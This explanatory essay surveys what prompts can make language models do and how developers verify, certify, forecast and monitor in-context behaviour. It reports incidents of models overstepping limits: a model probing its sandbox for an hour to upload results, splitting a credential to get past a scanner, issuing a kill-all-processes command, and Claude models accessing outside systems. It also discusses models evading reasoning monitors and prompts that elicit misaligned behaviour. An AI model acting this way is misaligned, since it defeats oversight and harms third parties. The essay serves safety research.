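Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, avoided both problems. They proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. In their construction, inputs lie on a sphere, and the prefix lists points p₁, …, p_N on the sphere together with the value of f at each. The head outputs

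Σₖ e^(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) f(pₖ) / Σₖ e^(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩)

where ⟨x, pₖ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the k-th point. This is a weighted average of the listed values, in which nearby points count most. A larger λ concentrates the weight on the nearest points.

A circle is enough to show how this works, although the theorem itself covers spheres with at least eight dimensions. Suppose the function is 3 − 2cos(angle) and the input is at 35°, so the right answer is 1.36. With evenly spaced points starting at 0°, the head outputs:

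| Points in the prefix | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

With only four points, a sharp focus just returns the value at 0°. With 36, it gives nearly the right answer.

The proof also bounds how many points are enough. For a sphere with m dimensions and permitted error ε, the bound is proportional to ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²). With m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10¹¹⁴. If the weights can be trained instead, halving the error typically multiplies the number of trainable values by only 2⁸ = 256. Petrov notes that the bound for prompts may be far from tight.

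The weights are also set by hand, mostly to zeros and ones, with a very large negative number that stops the input from attending to itself. The prefix sets λ through the size of its vectors, and the normalisation layers in real models would restrict that size. To cover functions from whole sequences to whole sequences, the construction needs more layers and an even more specific arrangement, which Petrov considers highly unlikely to arise from training on real data.

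Design choices can considerably change how long the prompt must be. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that replacing one activation function in the first layer greatly reduces the bound on the number of tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that one earlier construction would need a prompt of size more than 10^(10^640) to memorise two small input-output pairs.

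### Running a program from the prompt

A prompt can also contain instructions for a calculation. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single finite transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt, so prompting it is *Turing-complete*.

The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. For example, this program flips a digit:

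```
0: if the digit is 1, go to 3
1: write 1
2: halt
3: write 0
4: halt
```

The transformer carries out the program by writing each step as a token of reasoning. It doesn't store the tapes anywhere else, and works out their current contents by attending to the steps it has already written. If the digit is 1, it records the jump, writes 0 and halts. (The full construction also encodes the input so that a zero differs from a blank.)

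The program is finite but works for inputs of any length, so it can't be a list of answers. The transformer can't have memorised every computable function either, because there are infinitely many. The written steps are essential. Qiu and colleagues point out that transformers cannot even compute parity without them. A function that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs at most on the order of t log t tokens of reasoning.

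The proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the best match, whereas real models round their numbers and spread their attention. It also allows the transformer to write indefinitely, but a deployed model with a million-token window could not hold the record of a billion-step calculation without outside tools or memory.

### What changes when the weights are not hand-set

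Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network can approximate a broad class of smooth functions even when its weights are random and untrained rather than set by hand. They solve a system of equations to find a soft prompt that makes the network average known values, much like the head in the table above. The required prompt length depends on the network's width and on how large the prompt's vectors may be.

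This removes one objection to the earlier theorems but makes them less informative about language models. If an untrained network has the property, the property can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The soft prompt supplies all the information about the function, and the network only interpolates.

Researchers have also proved limits on what prompts can make trained networks do. Wang and colleagues constructed small datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce. They also found conditions under which prompts can at best make deeper transformers memorise data from invertible functions, which never give different inputs the same output. Under those conditions, no prompt could produce a classifier that gives two different reviews the same label.

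Another limit, identified by Petrov, is that a prefix cannot change the relative attention a first-layer head gives to the words that follow. If the head gives two words 60% and 40% of its attention, and a prefix takes half of the total, they get 30% and 20%, the same ratio. The prefix otherwise only adds its own contribution to the head's output. Later layers receive altered inputs, so their relative attention can change, but less freely than retraining the weights would allow. The universal construction gets around this limit because the input attends only to the prefix.

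The limit mattered in Petrov's experiments. He trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix gave 0%. He also trained a larger network to sort both ways and to add one or two to each digit. A prefix could make this network perform a new combination, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a similar but shallower network, a small weight update with as many trainable values as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task.

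These results fit the earlier evidence that models combine familiar steps more easily than they learn unfamiliar ones. However, the networks were tiny, and the failure of one short prefix doesn't show that a longer one would fail. A model trained on a large part of the web also starts with many more skills to combine.

### Behaviour that training weakens but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what a prompt can do to behaviour that a model already has. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

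P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. They assume that P₋ stays bad in every context, and that each sentence typical of it adds at least β, on average, to its log odds against P₊. They score behaviour from −1 to 1, and the bad component's expected score is at most γ. Their main theorem is that some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length of

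(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

This is the same log-odds arithmetic that describes demonstrations, with α as the prior and β as the rate of learning. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 in Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Further training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would raise the number only to 3.3. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one would have the same effect.

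Training could even shorten the required prompt. In a preliminary comparison, β was about five times larger in a model trained with human feedback than in its pretrained version. If training made the bad component a thousand times rarer but doubled β to 20, the required length would fall from 2.6 sentences to 1.6. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that training usually has this side effect. They do prove that a system prompt favouring good behaviour raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so a user would need more text.

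The abstract states the conclusion for any behaviour that has "a finite probability of being exhibited", but the theorem also requires the bad behaviour to be persistent and responsive to context. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence one time in a billion, whatever came before. The behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. This model has no bad component in the required sense, because the probability of n bad sentences in a row is 10^(−9n), which eventually falls below any fixed α.

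Trained models often respond to context in this way. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 13B chat lost its good behaviour at roughly the predicted rate, although they had to use a separately fine-tuned model in place of P₋ because nobody can extract the real component. The forum post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that Llama 3.3 70B's adoption of a persona followed a sigmoid curve as facts associated with that persona were added to the context. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found that narrow examples in the context could cause misaligned answers to unrelated, harmless questions in four model families. These findings support the pattern, but they don't establish that every unwanted behaviour has a persistent component.

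### Whether usefulness brings vulnerability with it

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) argues that this vulnerability makes the alignment problem intrinsically difficult to solve without severely undermining what models can do. Language models are useful largely because they can take on a task from instructions and examples in the prompt, and an attacker can use the same ability to bring out behaviour that training was meant to prevent. Existing alignment methods leave the ability in place, because a model without it would be far less useful. Millière defines alignment by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model has values.

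The argument depends on the premise that a model cannot respond flexibly to harmless instructions while resisting harmful ones. Instruction tuning offers some evidence against this, since it made PaLM models better at learning invented labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. Training can therefore strengthen one kind of response to context while weakening another, though blocking every harmful use would require much more.

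Petrov offers another explanation for successful attacks. If prompts mostly bring out skills that a model already has, attacks succeed because training has masked the unwanted skills instead of removing them. Removing those skills would then remedy the problem and leave in-context learning intact. But removal would not be enough if the context supplied the missing knowledge, as the documents in *CL-bench* do.

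Spelda and Stritecky (2025) show that someone who has access to an aligned model only through in-context learning can be provably unable to approximate how many mistakes it will make when it responds to restricted requests. The model's alignment can then be unpredictable.

Spelda and Stritecky think this unpredictability partly helps safety, because it also affects attackers. Someone who cannot estimate how far a model will depart from the safe responses used in its alignment training may be unable to misuse in-context learning predictably. This protection depends on limiting access to those responses, which they acknowledge makes it harder to align models democratically. Unpredictability can also hinder developers more than attackers. A developer must be able to forecast failures to promise a low failure rate, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success and no forecast.

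### From a prompt that exists to one that occurs

Harmful prompts can be hard to find by testing even if there are many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. If one in a trillion were harmful, there would be about 10⁸² harmful prompts, but testing a million prompts at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding any.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, with a further assumption about how much the evidence varies between texts, most sufficiently long texts typical of the bad component would be effective prompts. Under that assumption, attackers wouldn't have to search at random. Their theorem is therefore more informative about finding a prompt than the universal approximation theorems are. None of these theorems estimates how often ordinary users, documents or tools would produce such a context by accident.

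Petrov doubts that universal approximation is an immediate threat, because the proofs require the prompt to specify the whole function. Someone who has the full specification of a harmful calculation could run it without the model. He thinks the realistic concern is a prompt that combines the information in it with what the model learned in training. These theorems don't cover that case.

This reassurance is weaker for agents. An attacker who can run a program on their own computer may still want an agent to run it, because the agent has access to someone else's files or accounts. Petrov gives the example of an agent that comes across a long prompt on a web page while answering a question. In principle, such a prompt could change the agent's overall behaviour, not just the instruction it is following.

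## Whether in-context behaviour can be verified

A developer who releases a model has to make claims about contexts that nobody has tried. Anwar and colleagues argued that such claims are hard to support because nobody knows how in-context learning works. A more exact version of their argument has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context together.
2. Nobody can list all the contexts a deployed model will meet, or sample from all of them, before release.
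3. To infer what a model does in untested contexts from what it does in tested ones, an evaluator needs a rule for how the behaviour generalises.
4. Nobody has validated such a rule for frontier systems.

If all four premises are true, behavioural tests alone do not verify claims about all contexts. They might still verify weaker claims, such as claims about averages, and other kinds of evidence might verify the stronger ones. Each premise also has exceptions, and these are the cases in which developers can verify something today.

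### Fixing behaviour from outside the model

A model's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights, as swapping the labels in the dax and wug prompt shows. But a developer can make some properties of the output independent of the context. If software sets the probability of every token except "dax" and "wug" to zero before it picks one, the system will answer with one of those words whatever the prompt contains. The developer can know this without testing the model, although the restriction doesn't determine which word the system will choose.

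A similar method can keep a system to one topic. The developer trains a small second model only on text about that topic and never shows it the user's prompt. Let P(y | x) be the main model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and G(y) the small model's probability of the same reply. The software releases a reply only if

P(y | x) ≤ c · G(y)

where c is a fixed number. In any one attempt, no prompt can then make the system give reply y with a probability above c · G(y). Suppose c is 10¹⁰, and a small model trained on tax advice gives a total probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to all replies that explain how to make a weapon. Then no prompt can bring out such a reply more than once in a million attempts, on average. This holds for every context and needs no theory of in-context learning. The cost is that the software also blocks useful replies that the small model finds improbable, and it does nothing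 to stop bad tax advice.

Permissions offer the same kind of guarantee. An agent that has no access to a customer database can't delete it, whatever it reads. But the guarantee fails if the agent can get past the barrier that enforces it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that was taking part in a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded the results.

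### Restricting the deployment

Some deployments are narrow enough for a developer to test every context. For example, a tool that builds its prompts from five menus with ten options each has only 100,000 possible prompts. But a single free-text field makes testing every context impossible, and an agent's context is far less restricted than that. Narrow deployments also lack much of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

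A developer can instead release a model to a few users and watch how it behaves. OpenAI tested its long-running model before staff used it, but the tests missed failures that appeared during that use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

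Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, is the best way so far to make tests resemble real use. But the sandbox incident shows that replays of an older model's sessions are likely to miss contexts that a more capable model can create. Earlier models stopped when they met the barrier, so their transcripts would not contain the later model's hour of attempts.

### What a clean test shows

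Random sampling is the best counterexample to the idea that evaluators need a rule for how behaviour generalises. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this falls to about 5% when p is 3/n:

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

So if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

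| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 10,000 tests could still fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses. That failure rate may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they help someone make a weapon.

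The bound also depends on how the evaluator ran and graded the tests. A thousand prompts, each written in ten wordings, are not 10,000 independent tests. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound for 10,000 independent tests rises from 0.03% to about 0.04%.

The condition that breaks most easily is that tests and real uses share a distribution. Suppose 1% of real uses involve a kind of document that appears in none of the tests, and the model fails on 5% of those uses. It will then fail 50,000 times in 100 million uses, well above the supposed limit, and the tests will not detect these failures. Evaluation awareness can also break the condition, even when the test prompts resemble real ones. Sampling therefore relies on an assumption about which contexts will occur, rather than a rule for how behaviour generalises. It also does not measure the risk from a rare prompt that an attacker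 searches for.

A bound for single replies also weakens over a conversation. If each reply has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the chance that the whole conversation stays safe is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% for 100 turns, but only 37% for 1,000. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation, bounding safety within each group and across the moves between them, and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn. In tests on six language models, measured safety was higher than the certified bounds. An evaluator who uses such a bound has to show that its assumptions about how the margin changes hold for the model being evaluated.

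### Certificates over prompt distributions

In formal methods, the field that proves properties of software, a certificate usually covers every input. For language models, several research groups now issue certificates that cover a probability distribution of prompts instead. The evaluator writes a program to generate random prompts, then runs the model on a sample and calculates a range that contains the true success rate with high confidence. If 450 of 500 sampled prompts get an acceptable answer, the 95% range is about 87% to 92.5%. The rule of three applies the same reasoning to tests with no failures.

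The main advance is that evaluators state the set of prompts more precisely. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) certifies whether models treat groups of people alike. Each test uses a set of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's gender, and a judge compares the answers. The researchers put random prefixes in front of each set, so the certificate describes how the model behaves across many different openings. Prefixes that took little computation to generate were enough to expose bias in state-of-the-art models.

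*Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) bounds the chance that a model correctly answers a random question about material in its prompt, including questions from precision medicine. This task is closer to in-context learning, since the model has to use what it has just read. Ordinary noise in the prompts revealed previously unreported weaknesses.

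*Lumos* (2025) is a language in which evaluators can write such specifications for other distributions. One example tests whether a model reveals private email addresses. The program assembles a random opening from a set of sentences, one of which tells the model that it is helping to restore corrupted records, and adds a request to complete an address from a collection of real emails. The result is a lower and an upper bound on the chance that the model keeps the information private. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to the risk of catastrophic responses over a conversation.

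This method needs only the model's answers, so it works on even the largest commercial systems. But a certificate for random openings drawn from a fixed list of sentences doesn't cover openings made from other sentences, and an attacker has no reason to keep to the list. The word "certified" can easily suggest that those other openings are covered too.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a narrower certificate, a rigorous bound on the chance that a model produces a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Its method scales to state-of-the-art models. This is useful when the chance is tiny, because by the rule of three, plain sampling would need 30 million replies, all harmless, to show that the chance is below one in ten million. The method also produces examples of harmful replies, which developers can use for further training.

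### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The chance that one prompt produces a given behaviour can also be used to predict failures at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A test that records only whether a reply was harmful treats a prompt that produces a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts like one that never does. Measuring the probability preserves this difference, and the highest values in a small test show how the risk grows with scale.

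Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = k · n^(−s)

where k and s are numbers fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces dangerous instructions once in a million replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by a third.

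| Prompts | Expected chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and sampled one reply to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 prompts should include one that produces a bad reply about once in 60 attempts.

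Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used up to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of a model producing one specific harmful sentence.

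Forecasts of the risk from the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations tested, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts instead of extreme ones had an average error of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time, which is a much worse fault in a safety forecast than being too high.

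Low probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the instructions, no single prompt looks dangerous, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high although no single prompt was risky.

Another experiment varied the system prompt instead of the request. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

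The premise that nobody has validated a predictive rule for frontier systems is true of general rules, meaning those that cover contexts unlike the ones used to fit them. Jones and colleagues did validate a predictive rule on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when their study appeared, and Bigelow and colleagues validated an equation for narrower changes in behaviour on much smaller models. But Jones and colleagues drew their tests and simulated deployments from the same distribution, and they say that they did not study shifts between the two. Such shifts can occur in real deployments, because attackers adapt their prompts to a model and users put new models to new uses. Accurate forecasts on familiar tasks also do not validate a predictive rule for new ones, because a model that estimates a rule from its context and one that picks a rule from a stored list can agree on familiar tasks and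 diverge on new ones.

### Proofs from a model's mechanism

If researchers understood how a network computes its answers, they could in principle prove something about inputs they had never run. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation E of how a network works into a program, called a verifier, that uses the explanation and the weights θ to calculate a lower bound:

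V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy over the stated distribution of inputs

The bound is a proof, so unlike a statistical certificate it has no 5% chance of being wrong through bad luck in sampling.

With 100 possible numbers, a computer can run all 100 million inputs when K = 4, but not all 10⁴⁰ when K = 20. Suppose the explanation is that attention goes to the largest number and later weights copy that number to the output. A verifier could check from the weights that attention favours the larger number in each of the 10,000 possible pairs, then calculate how much the remaining attention to smaller numbers could disturb the answer. This method also tests the explanation, because the proof can be short and the bound tight if the explanation is accurate, but the bound will be low if it is wrong or incomplete.

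Gross and colleagues found that more understanding did give shorter proofs, but they also identified an obstacle to extending this to larger models, which they call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation is slightly off, and the leftover errors have no pattern that a proof can use, so the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. If 1,000 parts of a calculation may each be off by 0.01, the total error could be as large as 10, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. Assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones would avoid this problem, but the result would be a well-founded estimate rather than a proof, and it could fail in exactly the unusual contexts that evaluators worry about.

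The networks had one layer of attention and no feedforward layers or layer normalisation, so they were far simpler than a frontier model. Their task, finding the largest number, also has an exact mathematical definition. A proof that a model's replies are harmless would need a formal definition of harmlessness, which is harder to write, as well as an explanation of the network.

A compact proof starts from an existing explanation of how a model works, and researchers mostly lack such explanations for frontier models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into networks' mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

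Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems of direct use for safety. Lindsey (2026) explains a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact, but it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites both the difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms and the urgency of safety work, since Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The change therefore doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, but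 it makes proofs about frontier models unlikely to come soon from the teams with the best access to them.

### Watching the model in use

A monitor examines the context that has occurred, so it doesn't need a rule of generalisation to predict what a model will do in an untested one. It can support the claim that someone will notice a certain kind of failure, and perhaps stop it, but not the claim that the failure won't happen.

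Checking a model's actions one at a time is often not enough. In another case that OpenAI reports, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that scored them. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole credential. It also wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

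To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. In one missed action, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command failed only because the machine had stopped responding. A single command can do damage before a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions reacts. The replays are also limited evidence because the model did not always repeat the same behaviour.

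Developers can also search records afterwards, which takes fewer resources but comes too late to prevent the behaviour it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. That set contained the fourth incident, from January.

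Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about this kind of incident, which leaves obvious traces such as web addresses. But a search this large needs a very accurate reviewer. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find the four real incidents.

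Much monitoring relies on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and this may catch less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* also reports that training data describing monitors of written reasoning causes models to evade those monitors.

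Both problems are reasons to monitor activations as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours descriptions that carry more of the activation's information. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

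The training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Safety cases

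No single kind of evidence covers every context, so developers have started to combine several kinds in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned.

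By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each stage. During research, isolated environments contain the model. When staff use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards also have to prevent misuse by outsiders. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

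A safety case usually makes a claim about the whole system, which can be easier to support than a claim about the model because it doesn't require knowing what the model would do in every context. For the online shop's coding agent, the claim might be that the agent will not destroy customer records. Access controls support this claim in every context, as long as they work. Tests give an upper bound on how often the agent attempts something destructive in ordinary use, a monitor catches some of those attempts, and backups limit the damage from the rest.

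The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose tests bound destructive attempts at 0.03% of uses, and a monitor misses 5% of the attempts in its own tests. Multiplying the two gives at most 1,500 undetected attempts in 100 million uses. But an unusual context that causes the agent to make a destructive attempt may also cause the monitor to miss it, especially if the monitor is a similar language model reading the same text. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that actually occur, the bound rises to 15,000. To rule this out, a developer would have to measure how well the monitor works in the contexts that make the agent fail, which are the ones with the least data before release.
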